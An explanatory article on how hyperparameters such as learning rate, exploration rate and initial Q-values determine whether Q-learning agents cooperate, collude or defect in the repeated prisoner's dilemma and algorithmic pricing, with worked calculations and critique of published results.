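# How Training Settings Decide Whether Learning Agents Cooperate, Collude or Fight

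## Learning agents, their settings and the games that test them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Before training begins, the designer chooses settings called hyperparameters, which include how fast an agent revises its estimates, how much later rewards count, how often it tries something at random, and what estimates it starts from. These settings affect the speed and quality of learning, and when several agents learn at once, they can also determine whether the agents cooperate, collude or fight.

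In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) had a learning program play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that shared its estimates, an arrangement called self-play. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate. The researchers kept the game and payoffs the same and varied two settings, the size of the program's learning steps and how often it departed from the action it currently rated best. They ran 100 matches of 2,000 rounds for every combination. When the steps were small and departures were rare, the pair learned to cooperate with high probability. When the chance of a departure was 20% in every round, no match ended in cooperation.

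Like random departures, the learning rate can change whether agents cooperate. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where agents also respond to one another's reputations, raising only the learning rate moved them from a high level of cooperation to full defection.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), tell the game as a story about money. Alice and Bob have two dollars each and decide at the same moment whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, somewhere between 1 and 2, and the two then split it equally. Bertrand and colleagues set g at 1.8, which gives Alice these payoffs:

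| | Bob invests (cooperates) | Bob keeps his money (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests (cooperates) | R = $3.60 | S = $1.80 |
| Alice keeps her money (defects) | T = $3.80 | P = $2.00 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice earns 20 cents more by keeping her money, and the same is true for Bob. So both keep their money and end up with $2.00 when they could have had $3.60. The four payoffs are usually written as T for the temptation to defect, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection and S for the "sucker's" payoff. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who study repeated play usually also require 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

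A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma played once has only one, mutual defection. Repeating the game with no known last round adds others, because players can base each move on earlier ones. How much this helps sustain cooperation depends on the discount factor δ, the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's. With δ = 0.6, receiving $2 every round forever is worth $2/(1 − 0.6) = $5 today, and receiving $3.60 every round is worth $9.

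Most of the experiments give agents a memory of one round. An agent then finds itself in one of four states (both cooperated, both defected, only it defected, only the other did), and a strategy is a choice of action for each. That makes 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies. As Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, recount from earlier work, only three strategies can form a Nash equilibrium when both learners play them:

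- always defect;
- grim trigger, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and otherwise defects;
- win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round and otherwise defects.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, is missing from the list. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a learner playing against tit-for-tat does better by always cooperating if it weighs the future heavily, and by always defecting if it does not.

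Of the three equilibria, win-stay, lose-shift supports cooperation robustly. If two players using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by accident, both defect in the next round because their choices differed. They then return to cooperation because their choices matched. Under grim trigger, the same accident leaves both players defecting until they both cooperate by accident in the same round.

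The arithmetic behind win-stay, lose-shift is short. A player who defects on purpose earns T instead of R now and P instead of R in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if δ(R − P) exceeds T − R, or

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the investment game that means δ > 0.20/1.60 = 0.125, an easy condition. Other payoffs make it harder.

### Two sellers and their prices

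Price competition has the same structure. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a town with two widget merchants whose customers prefer the cheaper widget. Suppose a widget costs each merchant $2, each merchant can charge $6 or $5, and 100 customers buy one widget each from whoever is cheaper. If both charge $6, they split the customers and earn $200 each. If only one drops to $5, that merchant gets every customer and earns $300, while the other earns nothing. If both charge $5, they earn $150 each. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperating.

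Economists compare observed prices with two benchmarks. The competitive level is the price at the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. It is $5 in the example, and close to cost if the goods are identical and the merchants can undercut each other by pennies. The monopoly level is the price a single owner of both shops would pick, which is $6 in the example.

The merchants' gain from cooperating comes from their customers. At $6 each, the town pays $600 for its widgets instead of $500. In a real market, some people would also stop buying at the higher price, and the sellers wouldn't gain what those people lose. This is why the law has long forbidden sellers to agree on prices. Bertrand and colleagues note that economists treat cooperation among sellers as a harm, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly want their agents to cooperate and design algorithms for that purpose. In *Intrinsic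 fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) offer their results both to designers who want machines to cooperate and to regulators who want them to compete.

Collusion can loosely mean any price above the competitive level, but in the strict sense it means high prices that sellers maintain by punishing whoever undercuts. Agents with no memory of past play can't collude in the strict sense, because they can't make a price depend on what a rival did, though they can still end up with high prices. In the best-known pricing experiment, by Calvano and colleagues, sellers that remembered past prices learned strategies of reward and punishment.

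### How a Q-learner updates

Most of the agents in this literature use Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each state s and action a: its current estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. After each round it revises the one entry it has just used:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s,a) + α·[r + δ·max Q(s′,·)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it has moved to, and max Q(s′,·) is the highest estimate in that new state. The learning rate α sets the weight of the newest experience, from 0, where the agent never learns, to 1, where the newest experience replaces the old estimate entirely.

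Take the investment game with δ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. Both players defected in the last round. The agent's table puts defecting in this state at 6.0 and cooperating at 5.9, so it defects. So does its partner. The reward is 2, the new state is again mutual defection, and the highest estimate there is 6.0. The entry for defection becomes

0.9 × 6.0 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.6 × 6.0) = 5.4 + 0.56 = 5.96.

This is still above 5.9, so the agent will defect again. With α = 0.5, the same experience would have lowered the entry to 5.8, and the agent would have preferred to cooperate in the next round.

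Several experiments use variants of the rule. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply every reward by 1 − δ, which keeps the estimates on the scale of a single round's payoff and changes nothing else. Barfuss and Meylahn use a closely related rule called Expected SARSA, which replaces the highest estimate in the new state with an average over the actions the agent might take there, including random ones. Geng and colleagues let their agents collect a batch of experiences and update on the average.

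### Choosing and exploring

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that it had misjudged the others. The standard remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent takes the action it rates best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. The random action may also be the best-rated one, so with two actions the agent takes the lower-rated one with probability ε/2. Bertrand and colleagues instead define ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action, so their 0.2 would be 0.4 under the more common definition.

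The exploration rate may stay constant or fall over time, often as ε = e^(−βt), where t counts the rounds and β sets the speed of the decay. With β = 0.00001, an agent acts at random all of the time at the start, 37% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about once in 22,000 rounds after a million. Meylahn and Schäfer observe that many studies of pricing algorithms let exploration fade this way because learning then becomes effectively deterministic and the agents settle on a policy the researcher can inspect. They doubt that firms would do the same. Demand and rivals change, and an algorithm that has stopped exploring can't adapt. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which trained pairs of Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma under different decay rates, attributes much of the influence of settings to exploration.

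### One learner and several

When a Q-learner plays with a partner whose strategy never changes, it faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which for nearly all payoffs has exactly one best strategy. A classical result guarantees that Q-learning finds this strategy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule.

With a constant learning rate, the guarantee is weaker. Meylahn and Schäfer adapt an earlier bound on how far the estimates can be from the truth after K rounds. One part of the bound shrinks with every round, as (1 − α(1 − δ))^K, while the other is constant and proportional to √(α/(2 − α)). At δ = 0.6, the first part halves in 17 rounds for an agent with α = 0.1 and in 173 rounds for one with α = 0.01, but the slower agent's constant part is about a third as large. For a lone learner, then, a lower learning rate makes learning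 slower but more accurate, without changing which strategy is right.

The discount factor, δ, is an exception because it is part of the agent's goal. Against a win-stay, lose-shift partner in the investment game, the best reply after mutual cooperation is to cooperate if δ is above 0.125 and to defect if it is below. Changing δ arguably changes the game. Meylahn and Schäfer still count it among the algorithm's settings, with α and ε, and treat only the four payoffs as the environment. In practice, a programmer does choose δ. But the claim that settings decide outcomes "in the same game" is strongest for the learning rate, exploration and initial values.

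In the worked update, the agent defected, its partner defected, and the estimate fell from 6.0 to 5.96. Had the partner cooperated, the reward would have been 3.8, and if the best estimate in the new state were also 6.0, the entry would have risen to 6.14. The same action in the same state can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on what the partner does. If the partner's behavior is fixed, these outcomes occur in fixed proportions and the updates average out to a correct value. If the partner is also learning, the proportions change in response to the first agent's own moves. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment keeps changing because it includes the other learning agent.

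The classical guarantee assumes a stationary environment, so it does not apply when agents learn alongside each other. There may also be several equilibria rather than a single right answer for the agents to find. Each agent's settings affect the other's environment, which changes quickly if its partner has a high learning rate and is noisy if its partner explores a lot.

### Four ways a setting can matter

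A setting can determine which equilibria exist, which of them the agents reach, how long they stay there, and whether they settle soon enough to matter. Experimenters who report only a "rate of cooperation" can easily confuse these effects.

It is simplest to check whether an equilibrium exists. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021), Usui and Ueda used payoffs of T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, for which the condition above requires δ > 2/3. They simulated learners at δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2 and concluded that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only when δ is large enough.

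Exploration also matters here, because random moves disrupt the future cooperation that a patient player values. It can even sustain a resting point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Geng and colleagues study agents without memory in a donation game, where a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. They find a partly cooperative resting point as long as the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 for b = 4 and c = 1. Defection is still the better action at that point, but the agents explore too little to learn this.

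When several equilibria exist, the agents' starting estimates and learning rate can determine which one they reach. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024), a weak dilemma always led to mutual cooperation and a strong one always to mutual defection. In between, both outcomes were stable, and the starting estimates determined which the pair reached. The learning rate, α, also affects which equilibrium agents reach, even though it doesn't affect whether that equilibrium exists. Barfuss and Meylahn calculated how agents would learn if nothing after the starting point were random. At most 1.6% of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift when α was 1, whatever the other parameters, compared with 40% to 50% when α and ε were both below 0.1.

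An agent that never stops exploring can reach an equilibrium but won't stay there forever, because it will eventually meet a run of bad luck long enough to reverse the order of its estimates. For such agents, Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time spent in each pattern of play. *Learned Collusion* (2023) follows one pair from defection to cooperation and back. The two were stuck in mutual defection until round 2,120, when both happened to switch at the same time and their estimates rose. Spells of cooperation and disorder then alternated until one disorderly spell lasted so long that the estimates fell and the pair returned to defection. More experimentation and faster adaptation help such a pair escape defection but also shorten the cooperation that follows, so raising either setting has no consistent effect on the total time spent cooperating.

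The difference between whether an equilibrium exists and whether agents stay in it also helps explain the experiment by Bertrand and colleagues. They say cooperation was lost at a 20% chance of departure because win-stay, lose-shift was no longer stable. But with their payoffs and discount factor, their stability condition gives a limit closer to 26%. The equilibrium therefore probably still existed at 20%, and the noise kept the two agents from reaching it or staying in it.

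Time is the easiest of the four to overlook. Meylahn and Schäfer ran their simulations for 200 million rounds. Even then, they had to limit their main experiments to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 to be reasonably sure that the starting estimates no longer mattered by the end. A seller that revised its price once a minute would need 380 years to play that many rounds. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents, using the ordinary one-step update, took about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, or just under two years at the same pace.

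Some agents may never settle. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) shows learners with α = 0.8 overshooting a resting point and circling around it.

The length of a run can also affect whether a setting seems important. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) found that the boundary between cooperative and uncooperative games hardly depended on whether agents started with optimistic or pessimistic estimates. Bertrand and colleagues, however, found that unsuitable starting estimates prevented cooperation altogether. Schaefer's agents explored at a constant rate throughout, which gives early estimates time to lose their influence, while the agents in Bertrand and colleagues' experiment did not explore at all.

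## Initial values: how two learners leave mutual defection

An agent that never explores gives up an action only when its estimate of that action's value drops below its estimate for another. Two such agents that start out defecting will therefore keep defecting unless their starting estimates lead them to switch. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two Q-learners with a memory of one round can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift, and they gave a range of starting values that guarantees this.

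In this version of self-play, only the first player's experience updates the shared table. Earlier proofs, such as Banchio and Mantegazza's, covered averaged versions of learners without memory. These averaged versions have no equilibrium in which an agent assigns cooperation a higher value than defection.

### Whether cooperation can last

In the investment game, win-stay, lose-shift needs a δ above 0.125 if nobody explores. Bertrand and colleagues used δ = 0.6, so their agents were easily patient enough.

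Exploration narrows the margin. With ε as the probability of taking the lower-rated action, their formula for the investment game at δ = 0.6 puts the long-run advantage of cooperating after a matching round at

0.6 × (1 − 2ε) × (1.6 − 3.6ε) − 0.2.

The advantage is 0.76 without exploration, 0.40 at ε = 0.1 and 0.12 at ε = 0.2. It reaches zero at about ε = 0.255, above which win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium.

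### Three conditions on the starting estimates

Suppose both players have just defected and the table favors defection in every state. Let Q(DD,C) be the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection, Q(CC,D) the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation, and so on. With R again standing for the payoff of mutual cooperation and P for that of mutual defection, Bertrand and colleagues require that

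1. Q(DD,C) is above P/(1 − δ);
2. Q(DD,C) is below R/(1 − δ) − (R − P)/(1 − δ²), while Q(CC,C) is above that same number and also above Q(DD,D);
3. Q(CC,C) is below R/(1 − δ).

In the investment game, the first threshold is 2/0.4 = 5, the value of defecting together forever. The last is 3.6/0.4 = 9, the value of cooperating together forever. The middle one is 9 − 1.6/0.64 = 6.5, which is what a player would get by alternating between the two, starting with a round of mutual defection: $2, then $3.60, then $2 again. Apart from the comparison with Q(DD,D), the conditions come down to

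5 < Q(DD,C) < 6.5 < Q(CC,C) < 9.

Bertrand and colleagues call such starting values optimistic, meaning that they are higher than the optimal values. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8. An agent that started with this accurate estimate would miss the first condition by 0.2 and defect forever, so it has to start by overestimating the value of cooperation to leave mutual defection.

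Whether an initial value is optimistic also depends on how the designer scales the rewards. Subtracting $2 from every payoff leaves the strategic problem unchanged but lowers the three thresholds by 5, to 0, 1.5 and 4. A table filled with sixes and eights would then violate the second and third conditions. A programmer who recenters the rewards without adjusting the table therefore changes how optimistic the agents are at the start.

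### From defection to cooperation

Take α = 0.1, as in Bertrand and colleagues' example, and choose starting values that meet all three conditions:

- after mutual defection, 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating;
- after mutual cooperation, 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating.

The entries for mixed states can have any values that favor defection. Two players who read the same table and never explore always make the same choice, so they never enter a mixed state.

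**Always defect.** Each round of mutual defection pays $2 and leads back to the same state. Each update moves Q(DD,D) 4% of the way toward 5, first to 6.92, then to 6.84. Q(DD,C) stays at 6 because nobody has cooperated. After 17 rounds Q(DD,D) is 5.999, so cooperating now has the higher estimated value after mutual defection.

**Lose-shift.** Both learners now follow lose-shift, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting in every other state. In round 18 both cooperate, earn $3.60 and move to the mutual-cooperation state, where the best estimate is 8.5, so Q(DD,C) rises to 6.27. Defecting still has the higher estimate in that state, so both defect in round 19, and Q(CC,D) falls from 8.5 to 8.23. After two more rounds, Q(DD,C) is 6.50 and Q(CC,D) is 7.99, just below Q(CC,C), which is 8.

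**Win-stay, lose-shift.** From round 22 on, both players cooperate in every round. Each round moves Q(CC,C) closer to 9, while Q(CC,D) stays at 7.99.

The agents first leave mutual defection without any evidence that cooperation is worthwhile. They switch because defection returns less than they had estimated, which makes the untested alternative look better. The second change works the same way. Defecting after mutual cooperation repeatedly returns less than the agents estimated, so they lower their estimate for it.

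Here the learning rate mainly affects how long learning takes. Bertrand and colleagues show that each phase has a length proportional to 1/α, so at α = 0.01 the first phase takes 173 rounds instead of 17. Their theorem for learning without exploration places no limit on α, and with suitable starting values the learners reach the same outcome. They also changed the payoffs by raising the growth factor g from 1.75 to 1.9, and the pair reached cooperation sooner as g increased.

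### When the conditions fail

Bertrand and colleagues plotted three cases. The pair stayed at always defect when none of the conditions held, and reached win-stay, lose-shift when all three did. When only the first held, according to their slides, the pair alternated between lose-shift and always defect.

Their caption goes further and says that breaking any one condition prevents win-stay, lose-shift. The proof doesn't establish that. It shows that the conditions are sufficient, and applying the update rule to the worked example shows that they aren't all necessary:

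| Change to the starting estimates | Condition broken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Steady cooperation from round 22 |
| Q(DD,C) lowered to 4.5 | First | Mutual defection forever |
| Q(CC,C) lowered to 6.2 | Second | Lose-shift forever, with cooperation every other round |
| Q(CC,C) raised to 10 and Q(CC,D) to 10.5 | Third | Two relapses of one round each, then steady cooperation |

The first condition is necessary for a pair that starts this way. Q(DD,D) approaches 5 but never passes it, so an estimate of 4.5 for cooperating always stays below it.

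In the third row of the table, Q(CC,D) falls toward 6.5, the value of alternating, and stays above 6.2. The players earn an average of $2.80 a round, and their Q-values never favor cooperating again after both have cooperated. The pair may behave differently with other starting values. For instance, if Q(DD,C) drops below Q(DD,D) during the lose-shift phase, the pair returns to always defect for a while, as in the case on the slides.

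Breaking the third condition only delays the outcome. With Q(CC,C) at 10, the agents overestimate the value of even mutual cooperation, so the estimate declines toward 9 as they cooperate. Twice it drops below Q(CC,D), the estimate for defecting, and each time a single round of mutual defection lowers Q(CC,D). After the second time, Q(CC,D) is below 9, so Q(CC,C) can no longer fall below it.

So in this example, starting values that are far too optimistic about cooperation do little harm, but a slightly pessimistic value in the wrong entry is never corrected. Schaefer found a milder version of this asymmetry in agents that kept exploring. Pessimistic starting estimates made them cooperate less often across the whole range of parameters tested.

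### Adding exploration

Random actions disturb this path by taking the two learners into states they would otherwise have avoided. These actions also test value estimates that had persisted only because the learners had not tried the corresponding actions.

Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem covers agents that explore. It assumes the same starting conditions and an ε small enough for win-stay, lose-shift to exist. If p is the acceptable probability of failure, the learning rate must satisfy

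α ≤ C × log(1/ε)/log(1/p)

for some constant C. The pair then reaches a cooperative strategy with probability at least 1 − p, in a time proportional to 1/α. More exploration, or a stricter demand for reliability, calls for a smaller learning rate.

The theorem uses a broad definition of "cooperative" that includes lose-shift as well as win-stay, lose-shift, even though two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time and lose-shift isn't an equilibrium. The proof allows a pair to move back and forth between lose-shift and always defect before getting any further. The theorem also covers only whether agents reach a cooperative strategy, not how long they will keep to it if they continue to explore.

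The proof works by counting departures. A single update can change an estimate by at most α/(1 − δ) times the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, which is 0.5 in the worked example. If departures are few enough, they can't change the order of the estimates, and the pair follows nearly the same path as before. Bertrand and colleagues bound the chance of more than k departures in T rounds by 2^T × (2ε)^(k+1), which is very loose. It guarantees a positive probability that two agents play 17 rounds without a departure only if ε is below about four in a million. The actual probability is 71% at ε = 0.01 and about one in 2,000 at ε = 0.2.

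For practical exploration rates, the evidence comes from the simulations, which varied α and ε but always began with optimistic values. At α = 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01, the learners followed almost the same path as without exploration. Fewer runs ended in cooperation when the rate was 0.05, and fewer still when it was 0.1.

At ε = 0.2 no run ended in cooperation, even though cooperating still has a small advantage of 0.12. One reason seems to be that a single random defection by the partner can erase this advantage. The long-run value of cooperating after mutual cooperation is 7.84. If the partner then defects at random, which happens in one round out of five, a single update at α = 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.19, enough to put defection ahead. A smaller learning rate makes each of these drops smaller, which is probably part of why low α helped elsewhere in the sweep.

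The other reason is that exploration corrects the overestimate of Q(DD,C) that would have led the pair out of mutual defection. When a partner that favors defection cooperates by accident in a fifth of all rounds, always defecting is worth 5.9 instead of 5. Q(DD,D) therefore stops falling much sooner, and fewer starting values of Q(DD,C) can overtake it. The agents' own random cooperation also moves Q(DD,C) toward 5.7, the actual value of cooperating with such a partner.

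### Neural networks, where nobody sets the table

A designer can set a table's starting values directly, but deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, whose initial estimates come from random weights. Designers have no simple way to choose weights that satisfy the three conditions, so Bertrand and colleagues first trained the network against a random opponent.

Such an opponent cooperates half the time whatever has happened before, so always defecting is the only best reply. Its cooperation also inflates the agent's value estimates. In the investment game at δ = 0.6, defecting is worth (0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 2)/0.4 = 7.25 in every state, and cooperating for one round and then defecting is worth 7.05. An agent that has learned these values defects in every state, but its estimate for cooperating is far above the 4.8 that the same move is worth against a steady defector.

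These values don't quite meet the conditions, because Q(DD,C) should be below 6.5 and Q(CC,C) should be above Q(DD,D). But two players that share a table, start from these values and never explore still reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds at α = 0.1. Pretraining against a random opponent can therefore replace optimistic starting values, at least for learners that use a table.

The network was small, with two layers and 32 hidden units. After pretraining, it played against itself for 10,000 iterations while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Bertrand and colleagues show five runs, in which the agents reached win-stay, lose-shift at around iteration 6,000. The description of the experiment gives a discount factor of 0.6 and 500 iterations of pretraining, but the list of settings gives 0.8 and 600. Anyone reproducing the result would need to know which values the researchers used.

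The network reached the same strategy by a different path. Its agents first began to cooperate after rounds in which they had cooperated and their partner had defected, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Finally, they went back to defecting after being exploited. Rounds in which only one agent cooperates never occur in the tabular path without exploration. Bertrand and colleagues report no comparison run without pretraining, so the experiment shows that a network can arrive at win-stay, lose-shift, but not how much the initial estimates contributed.

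### Two players with one table

The proofs depend on self-play. Both players use the same estimates, so they switch from defection to cooperation in the same round, and neither player's first attempt to cooperate is met with defection.

Separate tables remove that coordination. For example, Alice and Bob might start with the values from the worked example, except that Bob's estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is 5.9 instead of 6, and both rate the best action after a mixed round at 6. After 17 rounds, Alice's estimates favor cooperating, but Bob's still favor defecting. Alice cooperates alone in round 18 and earns $1.80, and her estimate for cooperating falls to 5.94, below her estimate for defecting. Bob earns $3.80, and his estimate for defecting rises from 5.999 to 6.14. A difference of 0.1 in one starting value has therefore returned Alice to defection and moved Bob further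 from cooperation. They may still switch together later, but the proof no longer applies to them.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They say that agents still cooperate "most of the time" without self-play, moving among several strategies but mostly playing win-stay, lose-shift. They base this on an experiment by Barfuss and Meylahn, who gave two learners separate tables and started them from 1,000 random sets of estimates. By the end of the simulation, the agents almost always cooperated.

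That is good evidence that cooperation doesn't need a shared table. It is weaker evidence for the account based on optimistic starting values, because the agents also gave the future much more weight (δ = 0.98), explored throughout and played for far longer. Nearly all of the random starting points led to cooperation, so the starting values can't have had much effect on the outcome.

Barfuss and Meylahn's other calculations help explain the difference. Without the randomness of learning, at most half of the starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. The share rose above 80% in simulations that included randomness, where agents learned from batches of experience. Chance events moved many pairs out of the equilibrium their starting values had led them to. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that separate learners that never stop exploring approach the same long-run mix of strategies from any starting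 point if their learning rate is low enough.

Starting values matter more when separate learners average out the noise from exploration. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that hold their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, then move their estimates part of the way toward what they have just learned. The agents keep exploring, but with large enough batches their random moves largely average out. In the paper's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always defect and grim trigger are both equilibria for some combinations of δ and ε, and the agents' starting estimates determine which one they reach.

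The learning rate, here the size of that partial step, then matters more than it does in self-play without exploration. Martucci and colleagues find that changing it moves the boundary between the starting points that lead to each equilibrium. Smaller steps favor whichever equilibrium has the advantage in the gaps between the agents' estimates. That equilibrium is grim trigger with some payoffs and discount factors and always defect with others, so lowering the learning rate can make cooperation either more or less likely.

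## Constant exploration: how much of the time learners cooperate

Q-learners that never stop exploring have no final strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time that a pair spends cooperating. Their two learners have separate tables, a memory of one round, and constant learning and exploration rates. Unlike the self-play proof, the experiment does not rely on a shared table or well-chosen starting estimates.

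The measure also suits the economic question because customers lose from a high price for as long as sellers charge it. Two sellers that collude in 60% of periods do more harm than two that collude in 20%, even if neither pair ever settles. Meylahn and Schäfer recount that critics of earlier pricing experiments argued that apparent collusion might be an artifact of exploration falling to zero. That can't explain cooperation between learners that explore at a constant rate.

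### Which equilibrium is harder to leave

A pair stays in an equilibrium as long as each player's two estimates keep the same order in every state. Random actions push the estimates up and down. If the lower estimate overtakes the higher one in any state, that player's strategy changes and the pair may move to another equilibrium. This happens most easily in the state where the two estimates are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure an equilibrium's stability by the smallest gap between estimates. They predict that the pair will cooperate most of the time if this gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift than under always defect.

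The gaps are easiest to work out without exploration. Under always defect, the partner will defect in the next round whatever the player does now, so cooperating once only lowers the player's payoff in the current round, by P − S. The gap is therefore P − S in all four states.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the gap after a matching round is δ(R − P) − (T − R), the later loss from defecting minus the immediate gain. After a mixed round the gap is larger by (T − R) + (P − S), which makes the two matching states the weak points. Cooperation is thus harder to leave than defection if

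δ(R − P) > (T − R) + (P − S).

Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ(R − P) exceeds T − R. For agents to play it most of the time, it must also overcome P − S, the payoff gap that keeps players defecting. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium even when agents spend little time cooperating.

With exploration, the critical discount factor becomes

δc = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]},

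and cooperation should dominate if δ is above δc. Here ε has its usual meaning, so a player takes the lower-rated action with probability ε/2.

Exploration weakens cooperation much more than defection. The reward for cooperating depends on how both players act in the next round, and random actions make that reward less reliable. Under always defect, a player expects no reward in the next round for cooperating now, so random actions barely change how much better it is to defect.

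### One game at several exploration rates

Take a game with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0. The formulas give these values, with the last two columns calculated for δ = 0.65:

| Exploration rate ε | δ needed for win-stay, lose-shift to exist | δ needed for it to dominate (δc) | Smallest gap, win-stay, lose-shift | Smallest gap, always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.255 | 0.100 |
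| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.086 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 0.115 |

At δ = 0.65, raising the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the predicted outcome from mostly cooperation to mostly defection, with the switch at about 0.17. Win-stay, lose-shift remains an equilibrium up to about 0.33, so cooperation is still possible between 0.17 and 0.33 but should be less common than defection.

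The smaller the gap between a player's estimates for cooperating and defecting, the fewer random defections by the partner it takes to reverse their order. Under the update rule with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, one random defection lowers the estimate for cooperating by about 0.11. That is less than the gap of 0.165, so it takes two close together to reverse the order. At ε = 0.2, one random defection lowers the estimate by about 0.10, which is more than the gap of 0.086, so one is enough. Random defections also happen twice as often at this setting.

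Small changes in the payoffs have effects of similar size. At ε = 0.1, raising P from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the critical discount factor from 0.54 to 0.85. Raising P to 0.3 pushes the critical discount factor above 1, so no amount of patience would make cooperation dominate.

The formula may also help explain why no match ended in cooperation at an exploration rate of 0.2, the highest rate in the self-play experiment by Bertrand and colleagues. For their investment game at δ = 0.6, the formula gives a switch at 0.17 by their definition of the rate, while win-stay, lose-shift exists up to about 0.255. Their rate of 0.2 falls between the two. The comparison is loose, though, because their players shared a table and played only 2,000 rounds.

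### Testing the formula

To test the formula, Meylahn and Schäfer fixed T at 1 and S at 0, then combined 20 values of P, 19 values of R, four discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85, and three values each of α and ε (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2). They ran each of the 13,680 combinations from ten starting tables, with each run lasting 200 million periods, for a total of about 27 trillion periods. One starting table was filled with the highest possible estimate and one with the lowest. Three held the exact values of the three equilibria, and five were random.

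They tracked how much of the time both players used the same one of five strategies: always defect, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate, and the lose-shift strategy from the self-play proof, which they call anti-grim trigger. Together, these took up 77% to 90% of the time on average, depending on α and ε. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. They counted a combination of settings and payoffs as cooperative if win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate and lose-shift made up more than half of that time.

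They scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for cooperation and defection. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of predictions of that outcome that were correct) with recall (the share of actual cases of that outcome that were predicted). A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and its score hardly varied with α or ε but fell as δ rose. Moving the boundary in any direction made the predictions worse. These results are strong evidence for the formula, which Meylahn and Schäfer derived without fitting it to the simulations. But with α and ε both at 0.1, it still misclassified about a fifth of the cases belonging to one of the two outcomes.

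The score also depends on what counts as cooperation. When the researchers looked at actions instead of strategies, the formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting the same for mutual cooperation.

Part of the reason is that even a pair that sticks to win-stay, lose-shift spends time recovering from accidents. At ε = 0.2, both players cooperate in 67% of rounds, both defect in 15%, and one cooperates while the other defects in 18%. When Meylahn and Schäfer lowered the threshold to half the cooperation that win-stay, lose-shift would produce, the score rose to between 0.7 and 0.9.

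Rounds in which only one player cooperated were especially common near the boundary, and the two players were exploited about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the formula shows where defection stops dominating but is less reliable for predicting where full mutual cooperation begins.

### When the starting point stops mattering

The learning rate α doesn't appear in the formula because the gaps are differences between long-run values, which don't depend on α. The learning rate affects how far each surprise moves an estimate, and so how long a pair of learners stays in any equilibrium.

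Geng and colleagues calculate this effect for a simpler case, in which two learners share a table, have no memory and play a stag hunt. In this game R is greater than T, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. If agents explore rarely and average over B experiences before each update, the rates at which they leave the two equilibria are roughly

- leaving cooperation: exp[−B(R − T)²/(α(T − P)²)];
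- leaving defection: exp[−B(P − S)²/(α(R − S)²)].

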